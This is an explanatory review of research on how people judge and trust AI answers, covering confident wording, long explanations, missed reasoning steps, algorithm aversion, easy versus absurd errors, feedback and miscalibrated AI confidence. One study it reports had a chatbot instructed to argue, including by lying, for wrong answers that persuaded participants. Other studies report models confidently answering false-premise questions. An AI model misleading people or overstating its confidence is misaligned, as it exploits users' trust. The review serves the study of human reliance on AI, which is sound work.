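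Models rarely express uncertainty unless prompted to, and people rely on a plain statement ("The capital is Tarawa") even more than on one that claims certainty ("The capital is definitely Tarawa"). A claim of certainty raises the possibility of doubt and can put people off. Witten (2025), in *How the chatbot earns your Trust*, describes a small study by students at Aalborg University in Denmark. Its 24 participants generally found confident answers more credible, but some distrusted answers that sounded too confident.

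Longer explanations can also make people more confident in a language model's answers, even when the extra length doesn't make the answers more accurate. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found this in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), when they asked people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be correct. Participants already overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the explanations that the models wrote by default.

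People usually need effort and some knowledge of the subject to write a long, detailed explanation, so readers have reason to take length as a good sign. But a language model can produce a long explanation in seconds whether or not its answer is right. This fits Fan and colleagues' finding that participants who relied on the AI's explanation trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones.

### Missing steps

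*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared stated errors in an AI's reasoning with errors of omission. Each of the 800 participants saw one case: an image with a short description of a social situation, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the step-by-step reasoning behind the verdict. Some participants read sound reasoning. For the others, the researchers had removed an important step, inserted a contradiction or added a detail that appeared in neither the image nor the description.

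Participants first said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Reasoning | Said it contained an error (%) | Agreement with the verdict | Trust in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5 | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
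| Contradiction | 69.0 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Participants flagged missing steps about 24 percentage points more often than they wrongly flagged sound reasoning (the false-alarm rate). For contradictions and invented details, the difference was more than 50 points. Participants did somewhat better than chance at spotting missing steps, but most still missed them.

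Partial matching would predict this result. A contradiction puts two incompatible statements in front of the reader, and an invented detail clashes with the picture. But when a step is missing, everything that remains may fit, so the reader has to work out what the argument needs and check whether it is there. A doctor reading an incomplete clinical note has to do the same.

Everyday users probably catch fewer invented details than these participants did. The participants had the image and the description beside the reasoning, so they could compare them at a glance. A lawyer reading an invented citation has nothing on the page to compare it with. Every participant also had to answer a direct question about whether there was an error, which ordinary users have to think of asking themselves.

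Omissions were also the most common error when Park and colleagues examined unaltered reasoning from six AI models that can interpret images. When such models searched for the planted errors, they found most of the contradictions and invented details but, like people, were much less reliable at finding missing steps.

Trust and agreement ratings were closely correlated (0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation). People who agreed more with the verdict were also somewhat less likely to report an error (correlation −0.29). Park and colleagues conclude that people judge an AI mainly by whether they like its verdict, and scrutinise its reasoning less when they do. That is plausible for moral questions, on which most readers already have an opinion.

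The correlations fit other explanations too. Noticing an error may lower agreement, rather than agreement making people less attentive, because someone who spots a flaw in an argument has a reason to disagree with its conclusion. The very high correlation between agreement and trust may also come from the questions themselves, since people who have just said they agree with a judgement will tend to say they would trust the system to make similar ones.

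Park and colleagues varied the tone at random, so its effect is easier to interpret. Some participants read reasoning with phrases such as "without doubt", while others read neutral or hedged versions. Confident wording made people less likely to report an error. A participant with a 50% chance of reporting one under neutral wording would have about a 38% chance under confident wording. Agreement and trust hardly changed, so asking people how much they trust a system wouldn't have revealed the effect. However, the estimate combines flawed and sound reasoning, so some of the drop may come from fewer false alarms.

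### When careful reading is not enough

A reader who knows about these effects might try to correct for them by looking for signs of a bad answer, such as vagueness, odd phrasing or too much detail. This can work only if wrong answers differ from right ones in these ways. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) looked for such differences in answers from the small language model that Apple lets app developers run on users' devices.

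The model's stated confidence averaged 98.8 out of 100 on factual questions, yet 68% of its answers to them were both confident and wrong. The researchers collected 3,019 short answers with a stated confidence of at least 80. Of these, 858 were correct and 2,161 were wrong. They measured 15 features that a user could see, including length, ease of reading, hedging, specific detail and stated confidence, and trained a classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones using only these features.

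They scored the classifier by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The classifier scored 0.55, and a more flexible version scored 0.57. On answers from three other small models, the scores ranged from 0.54 for Google's Gemma to 0.64 for Mistral's Ministral, so some models' errors are a little easier to recognise by their form.

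The classifier used only the form of the answers and had no information about the subject. A reader who knows the capital of Kiribati can reject a wrong answer however well it reads. Short factual answers also offer few stylistic clues, and the largest commercial models may behave differently. But for answers like these, a reader without the relevant knowledge could do little better than guess, even after studying the wording carefully.

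The audit also included 110 questions with a false assumption, such as questions about a property of something that doesn't exist. Apple's model confidently answered 69% of them, compared with 7% for Ministral, in effect making the same mistake people make with Moses questions. A user who writes such a question has already overlooked the false assumption or believes it, so a fluent answer based on it will seem to confirm that the question made sense.

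Pandey and colleagues then tried other ways to identify wrong answers, this time on trivia questions and mathematical word problems. The model's stated confidence was almost useless on both. Response length did not help with the trivia questions but helped somewhat with the mathematics, where it scored 0.68, probably because the model wrote more when a problem was hard. If so, a longer response was a sign of error, whereas the people in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments took length as a sign of accuracy.

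Only repeated sampling worked well on both kinds of question, scoring 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on mathematics. The researchers asked the model the same question five times, with some randomness in its word choice, and compared the answers. A model that has learned a fact tends to give the same answer each time, while one that is guessing may give a different answer each time. When the researchers made the system decline to answer whenever its samples disagreed, confident answers to questions with false assumptions fell from 75% to 3%. The accuracy of the answers it still gave rose from 43% to 83%.

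Repeated sampling takes more computing and leaves more questions unanswered, including some that the model would have got right. It also can't catch every error. A model that has learned something false, such as a misconception that appears often in its training data, may repeat it in all five samples.

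## What does a glaring failure do to trust?

When people catch an AI's mistake, they have to decide how much it should lower their trust in the next answer. Before chatbots were common, psychologists studied this decision using statistical forecasting models, in the experiments that demonstrated algorithm aversion.

### Betting against the better forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with almost 2,400 participants. In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They read eight facts about a real past applicant, such as a test score and interview quality, and estimated that student's success as a percentile of the class. The researchers had also built a statistical model that made the same estimates from the same facts.

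Three of the four groups first practiced on 15 applicants. One group saw how accurate their own estimates were, another saw how accurate the model's were, and the third saw both. The fourth group skipped the practice. All participants then chose whether to be paid based on their own estimates or the model's for ten more applicants. They earned one dollar for each estimate within five percentiles of the truth.

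The model's estimates were off by about 22 percentiles on average, compared with about 27 for the participants' estimates, and choosing it would have earned them $1.78 instead of $1.38. But people who had seen its estimates were less likely to choose it than people who had not.

The same thing happened when people chose between the model's estimates and another participant's, so loyalty to their own work can't fully explain it. It also happened in two online experiments where the model had a much bigger advantage. Participants ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers, and their errors were almost twice as large as the model's.

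Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets of estimates saw the model do better. In three of the four experiments that allow the comparison, even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen it perform. In the fourth, the difference could be due to chance.

Participants were more lenient towards their own mistakes. The table shows their average confidence in the first experiment, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot).

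| What participants saw in practice | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Their own estimates | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| The model's estimates | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

Seeing the model's estimates lowered people's confidence in it by about half a point. People who saw only their own estimates lost about a quarter of a point of confidence in themselves, a drop that could be due to chance.

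Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable, because people had expected far too much of it. In the larger airline experiment, participants who had seen no estimates thought the model would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only six exactly right. Those who had seen its estimates still expected about 15.

People who had seen the model err were about equally confident in it and in the human forecaster, yet most of them made the costly mistake of betting on the human. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that most people choose a model only when they have more confidence in it than in the human. A modest loss of confidence can therefore change the decision. In the larger airline experiment, some participants believed the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right. Even among them, 63% bet on the model if they had not seen it perform, and 55% did if they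 had.

Participants also thought the model was better than the human forecaster at avoiding obvious mistakes, but worse at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If people see chatbots the same way, an obvious mistake will surprise them more from a chatbot than from a person, and they will expect the chatbot to repeat it. However, these questions were exploratory, and the study did not test whether the answers explain participants' choices.

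The model's mistakes were plausible rather than glaring. An estimate that a student finished in the 70th percentile looks fine until the true figure, say the 45th, appears beside it. Participants saw the errors because the researchers showed them the true percentile after every estimate.

### Trust before any known error

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, seem to have found the opposite. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice that the answer was 163 pounds, and could then revise their guess. The advice was nearly perfect, since the person weighed 164 pounds. Some participants read that it came from an algorithm and the others that it came from other people. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards it:

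weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, sees advice of 163 and changes to 153 has moved halfway to the advice, giving it a weight of 50%. On average, participants gave the advice a weight of 45% when they thought an algorithm had produced it and 30% when they thought people had.

The preference for algorithms also held when people predicted the chart positions of songs and whether one person would find another attractive. Logg and colleagues asked 119 specialist researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average they wrongly predicted that people would give the algorithm's advice less weight.

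Another of their experiments used the airline task from *Algorithm Aversion*. Before making any estimates, 88% of participants chose the algorithm over another participant to determine their bonus, and 66% chose it over themselves.

Logg and colleagues point out that the two sets of results are compatible. Their participants knew nothing about the algorithm's past performance. In the earlier experiments, too, people who had not seen the model perform either preferred it or were about evenly split. People seem to start with a fairly high opinion of algorithms and lower it when they learn of errors. A chatbot user who has met only plausible errors and checked none of them is in much the same position as Logg and colleagues' participants, because that user knows of no failures.

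Expertise changes this starting point. In a further experiment, 70 US national security professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants who received the same advice from an algorithm. Experience helped radiologists resist wrong suggestions about breast X-rays, but experts who habitually discount advice also reject correct suggestions.

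### Failing at something easy

A forecasting model's errors differ mainly in size. Other systems sometimes fail at tasks anyone could do, and these failures may damage trust more than their number justifies.

Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson tested this in 2006 with an automated aid that helped people search for targets. In their first experiment, the aid missed either easy targets or difficult ones. A missed easy target is a glaring error, because the person can see the target without help. Participants whose aid failed on easy targets trusted it less and disagreed with it more often on difficult targets, where they had most to gain from its help. They were also more willing to report a target on weak evidence, and they performed worse overall. A second experiment included aids that raised false alarms, with similar results.

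Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) explain such reactions in *Human Learning about AI* with a model they call *human projection*. When people judge another person's ability, they usually assume that tasks run from easy to hard and that able people succeed more often at all of them. Under these assumptions, failing an easy task is much stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one.

Suppose a student is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong student solves 99% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, and a weak student solves 80% and 20%. The table shows how one result should change the probability that the student is strong, which starts at 50%.

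| Result | Chance that the student is strong (%) |
|---|---|
| Fails an easy problem | 5 |
| Fails a hard problem | 33 |
| Solves an easy problem | 55 |
| Solves a hard problem | 75 |

This reasoning works for students. It goes wrong with an AI if people assume that what is hard for humans is also hard for the machine. Dreyfuss and Raux write the assumption as a weighted average:

perceived difficulty for AI = *λ* × difficulty for humans + (1 − *λ*) × actual difficulty for AI

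The weight *λ* (lambda) runs from 0, where people know exactly which tasks are difficult for the AI, to 1, where they judge it entirely by human standards. If the AI's failures are unrelated to how difficult humans find a problem, then a failure on an easy problem is no stronger evidence of low ability than a failure on a hard one. People who project will still treat the easy failure as much worse.

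### ChatGPT and school mathematics

To test the model, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks that differed in difficulty for people and AI. They gave 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test to adults and to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. ChatGPT answered 82% correctly and the adults 67%. The adults did much worse on some questions than on others, but ChatGPT missed around a fifth of the questions whether people found them easy or hard.

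In the next experiment, participants tried ten of the questions themselves and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had answered each one correctly, with a small bonus for accurate estimates. They gave it about a 90% chance on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest. ChatGPT's actual accuracy hardly varied with difficulty, so they overestimated it on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones. A separate group made the same estimates for a randomly chosen person, and these fell about twice as steeply, from 85% to 30%. People therefore seem to expect questions that are hard for humans to be hard for AI too, but less so, or else they think machines are better at mathematics in general.

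The researchers then showed each participant one ChatGPT answer to another question, marked right or wrong, and asked again about a hard question that the participant had already considered. Confidence fell further after a failure on an easy question than on a hard one, as the model predicts. The measured relationship implies a difference of about five percentage points for the questions in the experiment. Difficulty mattered more for successes, where a correct answer to a hard question raised confidence by about 13 points more than a correct answer to an easy one.

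Because successes have a large effect, projection can also cause over-reliance. Someone who sees an AI solve a problem that defeats most people may conclude that it must be good at simple ones too. Dreyfuss and Raux show mathematically that a person who projects completely will end up using the AI for everything or for nothing, even when the best policy is to use it only for the hard tasks.

The experiment testing this used two sets of problems. People solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to a person or the AI and saw whether their choice succeeded. At the end they chose who should solve ten more problems of each kind. The best decision was to give the easy ones to people and the hard ones to the AI.

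For 59 participants, the AI had a name, Morgan, and typed out its sample answers like a chatbot. For the other 58, it was a "black box" without human features.

| | Morgan (%) | Black box (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave both sets to the AI | 34 | 15 |
| Made the best choice | 55 | 73 |

Making the AI seem less human apparently helped people accept that it could be good at hard problems and mediocre at easy ones, but the groups were small. In an earlier run with 309 people, fewer participants also gave both sets to the black box, but the results didn't show that more of them made the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think many people in that run misjudged which set was harder for humans, so they labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school" in the second run.

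GPT-3.5 is out of date, and current models are far better at mathematics. But the experiments measured how people reason about an AI's failures, and people can make the same inference from the errors newer models still make.

People extend their conclusions about a model to some subjects but not others. According to Dreyfuss and Raux's summary of *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024), people used a model's performance in mathematics to predict its performance in physics, but not in literature. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people see mathematics and physics as requiring related abilities. A silly mistake in arithmetic may therefore reduce people's trust in a chatbot's physics but not in its poetry. This is a form of what Lee and See call specificity, but it helps users only if the model's abilities are related in the way they expect.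 Vafa and colleagues found that people's predictions could be inaccurate, especially for larger models.

### A parenting chatbot

An error can also be glaring because the answer is absurd, no matter how hard the question is. Dreyfuss and Raux studied such errors with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matched each user's question to a stored question and displayed an answer that the website's staff had already approved. When it failed, it typically gave sound advice about something the user had not asked about.

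Some of these failures are easier to understand than others. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, a person might plausibly mishear the question and give advice on whether to install the seat in the front or the back. Hardly anyone would give advice on brands of baby food, though neither answer helps the parent.

The researchers looked for pairs of real conversations in which two users asked the same question in different words and Dewey misunderstood both. They labelled about 2,200 conversations by hand and found around 40 such pairs. Parents then rated how useful each answer was and how likely a reasonable person was to misunderstand the question in the same way. That left five pairs in which the two answers were equally useless but one mistake was clearly more reasonable.

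The 905 participants in the main experiment were parents or expected to become parents. Each read three conversations in which Dewey gave useful answers, then two in which it failed. One group of 451 saw the more reasonable mistake from each pair, and the other 454 participants saw the less reasonable one. After every conversation, participants estimated how often the chatbot answered correctly and rated their trust in it from 1 to 7. At the end they chose between a link to the chatbot and a link to a collection of parenting articles.

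Both groups lost confidence after the failures, but in the group that saw the less reasonable mistakes, estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% more and trust fell 75% more. The two groups also behaved differently.

| | More reasonable mistakes (%) | Less reasonable mistakes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the link to the chatbot | 49 | 39 |
| Used the chatbot within three weeks | 3.3 | 1.3 |

The figures for later use represent roughly fifteen people in one group and six in the other, so the choice of link is much stronger evidence. But participants made that choice in a paid survey, where they read other people's conversations. A parent who urgently needs an answer might react more strongly to being told about baby food.

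Dreyfuss and Raux argue that the larger loss of trust was a mistake, because Dewey was highly accurate overall and both kinds of failure were equally useless. Their argument is weaker for Dewey than for mathematics, where they measured how ChatGPT's failures related to how hard the problems were for humans. A matching system that confuses car seats with baby food might really be worse than one that confuses two questions about car seats. Users may also reasonably prefer a system whose mistakes are close to the subject.

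The groups may also have differed because some participants in the main experiment missed the failure rather than forgave it. The parents who rated usefulness were warned that some answers might seem useful at a glance but weren't. In the main experiment, the researchers urged people to read carefully and highlighted the questions that Dewey had misunderstood, but some participants may still have mistaken the car-seat installation advice for a fair answer and so kept their trust. The result probably combines both effects.

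### When easy failures cost no more than hard ones

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) predicted that failures on easy tasks would do more damage than failures on hard ones, and registered the prediction before collecting data. They tested 577 American adults with an AI tool that turned written instructions into diagrams of connected boxes.

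Participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams, ranging from three boxes in a line to seven boxes with a fork or similar complication. The researchers made it fail on one, three or five of them. The failures were on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others. Everyone then saw a summary of the results, including the error percentage.

In the second stage, participants bid to use the tool on new diagrams, with instructions they wrote themselves. They earned 50 cents if the tool produced the right diagram. For each diagram, the computer drew a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Because people pay the random price rather than their bid, they do best by bidding what they think using the tool is worth. Someone who expects to succeed half the time should bid 25 cents.

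The table compares the average bids with what the chance would be worth if the tool kept succeeding at the rate participants had just seen.

| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid (cents) | Value at the same success rate (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 45 |
| 3 | 24 | 35 |
| 5 | 21 | 25 |

More errors led to lower bids, as Anthis and colleagues had predicted. But participants bid an average of 23 cents after seeing the tool fail on simple diagrams and 25 cents after seeing it fail on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The damage from easy failures also did not grow when there were several of them.

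The result rules out a large effect but not a small one. Given the uncertainty in the estimate, easy failures could have lowered bids by around three cents more than hard failures, which is about the same drop as two additional errors produced. Bids also responded weakly to the error rate itself, falling by six cents between one and five errors while the value in the table falls by 20. Participants may have doubted their own ability to write good instructions, or disliked the risk of losing money, and either would make bids a less sensitive measure of trust in the tool.

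The conflict with Dreyfuss and Raux may therefore come partly from how Anthis and colleagues measured trust. Their participants also answered survey questions before and after the experiment about how useful they expected AI to be, and easy failures did more damage on this measure. People may lower their opinion of a tool without changing what they will pay for it. This can't be the full explanation, because the parents in the Dewey experiment changed their behaviour as well as their opinions.

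The tasks were also very different. Adults can draw a diagram of three boxes or of seven, so the easy and hard tasks were closer in difficulty than in mathematics, where some questions were too hard for most people. Anthis and colleagues varied which diagrams the tool failed on, whereas the Dewey experiment varied how strange the answers were. An absurd answer might damage trust even if failing at a simple task does not.

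The summary of error rates seems to me the most important difference in design.

 

Dreyfuss and Raux's participants had to judge an AI from one mathematics answer or a handful of conversations, so the kind of failure they saw was some of their best evidence of its ability. Anthis and colleagues' participants saw ten attempts and then read the error rate. Once people know that a tool fails three times in ten, they have less need to guess how able it is from how silly its failures look.

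The ten attempts also ran in order of difficulty, which made the pattern easier to see. Someone who noticed that the tool failed only on simple diagrams could bid less for those and more for complex ones, and the average bid might hardly change. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an AI with unhuman weaknesses as long as they can tell what they are. People rely on calculators, for example, which are superhuman at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation.

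Familiarity with AI may matter too. Among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five failures bid less when the failures were on simple diagrams. People who followed AI more closely showed no such difference, perhaps because they had already heard that it can fail at simple things. If so, failures on simple tasks may damage trust less as more people hear about them. This comparison was exploratory and covers a small part of the sample.

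No experiment has yet varied these factors together, so the conflict is unresolved. The evidence that errors people know about reduce trust is much stronger than the evidence that easy or absurd errors reduce it more than other errors do. This extra loss of trust seems most likely when people have seen only a few answers and have no other information about how often the system fails.

### Errors that users never discover

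In all these experiments, the researchers either told participants about the failure or put it where they could see it. Dietvorst and colleagues displayed the true result beside each estimate, and Dreyfuss and Raux marked ChatGPT's answers right or wrong. The parents could compare Dewey's answer with the question, and the diagram tool's users could compare its output with a sketch. The experiments therefore measure how people respond to a known error, which is only one part of how errors affect trust in everyday use:

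trust lost = errors made × share noticed × trust lost per noticed error

Users are less likely to notice plausible errors, and Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors they do not see.

Suppose one chatbot makes 10 errors in 1,000 answers, all glaring, and its user notices all 10. Another makes 40 errors in as many answers, all plausible, and its user discovers one in five by checking. The second chatbot is wrong four times as often, but its user knows of only 8 errors. If every known error reduces trust by the same amount, as the diagram experiment suggests, the more accurate chatbot loses slightly more trust. If absurd errors reduce trust more than other errors, as they did with Dewey, the gap is wider.

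## Can users learn from experience how far to trust an AI?

Someone who uses a chatbot every day sees hundreds of its answers, but an answer is evidence of the chatbot's reliability only if she finds out whether it was right. The errors she misses look to her like right answers.

### What one user sees in 100 answers

In an invented example, a chatbot gives a user 100 answers, of which 86 are right, four contain glaring errors and ten contain plausible ones. She catches 95% of the glaring errors, occasionally missing one because she is skimming. She catches 20% of the plausible errors by checking some answers. She never rejects a right answer.

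On average she catches 3.8 glaring errors and 2 plausible ones, or 5.8 in all. If she assumes those are all the errors, she will think the chatbot is right about 94% of the time, when the true figure is 86%.

Now suppose an update turns all four glaring errors into right answers and leaves the plausible errors alone.

| | Before the update | After the update | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in 100 answers | 14 | 10 | −29% |
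| Errors she catches | 5.8 | 2.0 | −66% |
| Errors she accepts | 8.2 | 8.0 | −2% |
| Wrong share of the answers she accepts | 8.7% | 8.2% | −6% |

To her, two-thirds of the errors seem to be gone. The update did give her four more right answers, but the answers she acts on are hardly more reliable than before, because she was already rejecting nearly all the glaring errors.

For simplicity, these sums assume that she never rejects a right answer, but real users sometimes do. If she rejected 5% of right answers, she would count about 10 errors before the update and 6.5 after it. Her first count would be closer to the true 14, but only by coincidence, since about four of the ten would be right answers. She would also draw the wrong conclusions about where the chatbot fails.

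Psychologists often describe this kind of learning with a simple rule, which Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, apply to trust in AI. In its simplest form:

change in trust = learning rate × (outcome − expected accuracy)

The outcome is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A user who expects 90% accuracy loses nine times as much trust from an error as she gains from a right answer, if she learns equally fast from both. An error she mistakes for a right answer counts as a 1, so her trust rises slightly. She might instead ignore answers she can't judge, and then her trust doesn't change.

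### Advisers that were always right or always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people can judge an AI's reliability without learning the right answers. Participants in their four experiments first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. One question was what happens to the water level in a swimming pool when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the water. (It falls.) The questions were hard enough that participants in the first two experiments got only about half right, no better than guessing.

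Participants then discussed five of their answers with an adviser, usually a chatbot, and could change each answer afterwards. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to defend and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, it built a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers recorded how many people switched. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

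The table shows the percentage who switched to the chatbot's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Ground-truth feedback | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | 95 | 80 | 61 |
| 2 (128 students) | No | 90 | 88 | 89 |
| 3 (203 students) | Yes | 67 | – | 21 |
| 3 (same students, other half) | No | 38 | – | 48 |
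| 4 (140 US adults) | Yes | 90 | 55 | – |

The third experiment is the most informative, because it randomly assigned people to get feedback or not. Its fifth question was also one that the participant had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, so everyone who switched gave up a right answer for a wrong one. With feedback, 21% switched if the adviser had been wrong on all four earlier questions. Without feedback, 48% switched if the adviser had always been wrong and 38% if it had always been right, a difference that could be due to chance. There was therefore no sign that, without feedback, the wrong answers made people less willing to follow the adviser.

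Feedback did not protect everyone, though. Among people who had learned that their adviser was right four times out of four, 67% followed its advice the first time it was wrong. They had good reason to trust it, because it had disagreed with them twice before on questions they felt sure about, and both times the feedback showed that they were wrong. Users of a leading chatbot are more like these people than like people with a very poor adviser, because their chatbot is usually right too.

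In the first two experiments, participants were unsure about the fifth question, and the adviser was right for about half of them. That 61% followed an adviser they knew had been wrong four times in a row is less surprising than it seems, because Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. People with almost no confidence in an answer have little reason to keep it. Still, most of these participants did not use the adviser's record to pick the other answer, even though on a question with two options an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right.

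Part of the third experiment replaced the conversation with a single line that named an answer and gave no reasons. Without the chatbot's arguments, far fewer people were convinced, but feedback still helped them learn from the source's record, much as it had in the conversations. With feedback, 25% followed a hint from a previously reliable source and 6% followed one from an unreliable source, compared with 19% and 16% without feedback.

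In the fourth experiment, some participants had another person as their adviser. The chatbot's success rose from 55% when it had been right half the time to 90% when it had been right every time, while a human adviser's rose only from 45% to 51%. Jones and colleagues suggest that the human advisers often knew too little to explain even a right answer convincingly.

### Trust that starts high

In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, 83% of the people who disagreed with the chatbot came to agree with it in the first conversation. The researchers had expected people to distrust it until it proved itself. In the first experiment, the success rate of the adviser that was always wrong fell from 56% to 35% over four conversations as people received feedback. Without feedback, in the second experiment, the rate did not change steadily. The researchers conclude that trust in these systems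 starts high and is lost rather than gained.

The third experiment fits this conclusion less well, because more people followed the reliable adviser when they got feedback than when they didn't. But without feedback, reliance did not rise steadily, as it should have if people had counted every unverified answer as a success. These participants seem to have treated such answers as no evidence, though five conversations may be too few to show a rise.

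Participants did sometimes notice that the adviser was wrong. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, without feedback, it persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the right answer and 48% when it argued for the wrong one. Yet the people who had resisted its false claims were no more sceptical of it in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that these people were confident enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. The 100-answer example may therefore be too generous, since it assumes that every error the user catches counts against the chatbot.

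The design also made learning without feedback unusually hard. Participants had been wrong on two of the first four questions, and every adviser, however accurate, disagreed with them on two. Participants who judged an adviser by their own opinions therefore had little basis for telling a good one from a bad one. In ordinary use, people who know a subject would disagree with a bad adviser more often than with a good one.

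The percentages may not apply to everyday chatbots for other reasons too. The models argued for assigned answers, right or wrong, whereas a chatbot's mistakes are usually inadvertent, and it may defend them less skilfully. Participants weren't paid for accuracy, and each had only five short conversations. All the evidence on what happens without feedback comes from students at one American university, because everyone in the fourth experiment received feedback. The experiments show convincingly that feedback matters, but they don't show how much a user might learn without it over months.

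### Agreement in place of feedback

When people can't find out who is right, they tend to judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, varied an adviser's accuracy and its rate of agreement separately. Without feedback, participants' reported trust followed agreement, not accuracy. With feedback, agreement still had some influence on trust.

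Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found the same habit with AI. They asked 301 people to predict whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. Most people felt confident about the first 20 cases, though often wrongly. Three models gave advice. All were right on 70% of these cases, but one agreed with the majority's opinion on 40% of them, another on 70% and the third on 100%.

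In ten further cases, where all the models gave identical advice, people followed the most agreeable model more than the least agreeable one. They also thought it was more accurate. This happened whether that advice was right or wrong.

Users who are usually right can reasonably judge an AI by whether it agrees with them. But users with a misconception come to trust a model that shares it, and think a model that contradicts it has made a glaring error. Jones and colleagues' participants were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence, so agreement is a poor guide on questions like those.

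In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 people the model's overall accuracy, either 50% or 80%, after the first 20 cases. From then on, how much people relied on the model depended on that figure, and no longer on how often it had agreed with them. Chatbot users seldom have such a figure for the questions they ask.

### When an AI misstates its own confidence

An AI can also tell users how sure it is, which would help if they could judge whether to believe it. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked people to say whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Each experiment had 126 participants in three equal groups, and the AI's stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

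In the first experiment, participants practised on ten photographs without learning the answers, then said whether the AI was underconfident, overconfident or about right. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one identified the problem, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Most people thought the AI's confidence was about right.

They could hardly have done better, because the gap between 70% and 80% is one photograph in ten and they didn't know which of the AI's answers were wrong. Their own opinions were a poor check, since people got about 65% of the photographs right unaided.

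The error they overlooked affected the next 30 photographs. Li and colleagues' measure of over-reliance was 41% with the overconfident AI and 28% with the AI whose confidence was accurate. People with the underconfident AI rejected more of its right answers. The AI's advice raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points when its confidence was accurate and by about 7 when its confidence was too high or too low.

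During practice, participants in the second experiment read a description of the AI's confidence problem, learned after each photograph whether they had been right, and saw the overall accuracy at the end. About three-quarters now identified the problem, though this partly reflects memory, since they had just read about it. Over-reliance on the overconfident AI fell to 32%, but people also rejected more of its right answers, and the benefit of its advice barely changed. Knowing that the AI exaggerated its confidence lowered their trust in its answers too, although it was right as often as before.

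The wording of the warning may have contributed. Its example of overconfidence was an AI whose stated confidence is 90% but which is right 70% of the time, twice the gap that participants faced. Some participants may simply have corrected for the problem as the warning described it.

People learn better with more practice and a clearer signal. Li and Steyvers asked 200 people to judge, 50 times each, whether an AI had correctly identified the most common colour of dot in a brief animation. The colours were in fact equally common, so only the AI's stated confidence could help. Participants learned the outcome immediately after each judgement. With an overconfident AI, the share of correct judgements rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten, so people can evidently learn to discount an AI's overconfidence.

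They found it harder when the AI was more often right at low confidence than at high. Accuracy in that group reached only 69%, and 44% of its members never did much better than guessing. The other groups had an easier task than chatbot users do, because the AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. Rathi and colleagues found that the confident wording of real language models is much less informative. Few users also find out right away whether each of 50 answers in a row was correct.

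### What users say about their own trust

People who use chatbots in daily life give a more encouraging account. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people online, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, using multiple-choice and open questions. About two-thirds said they had encountered hallucinations. When asked how this affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a slight drop and 31% a large drop.

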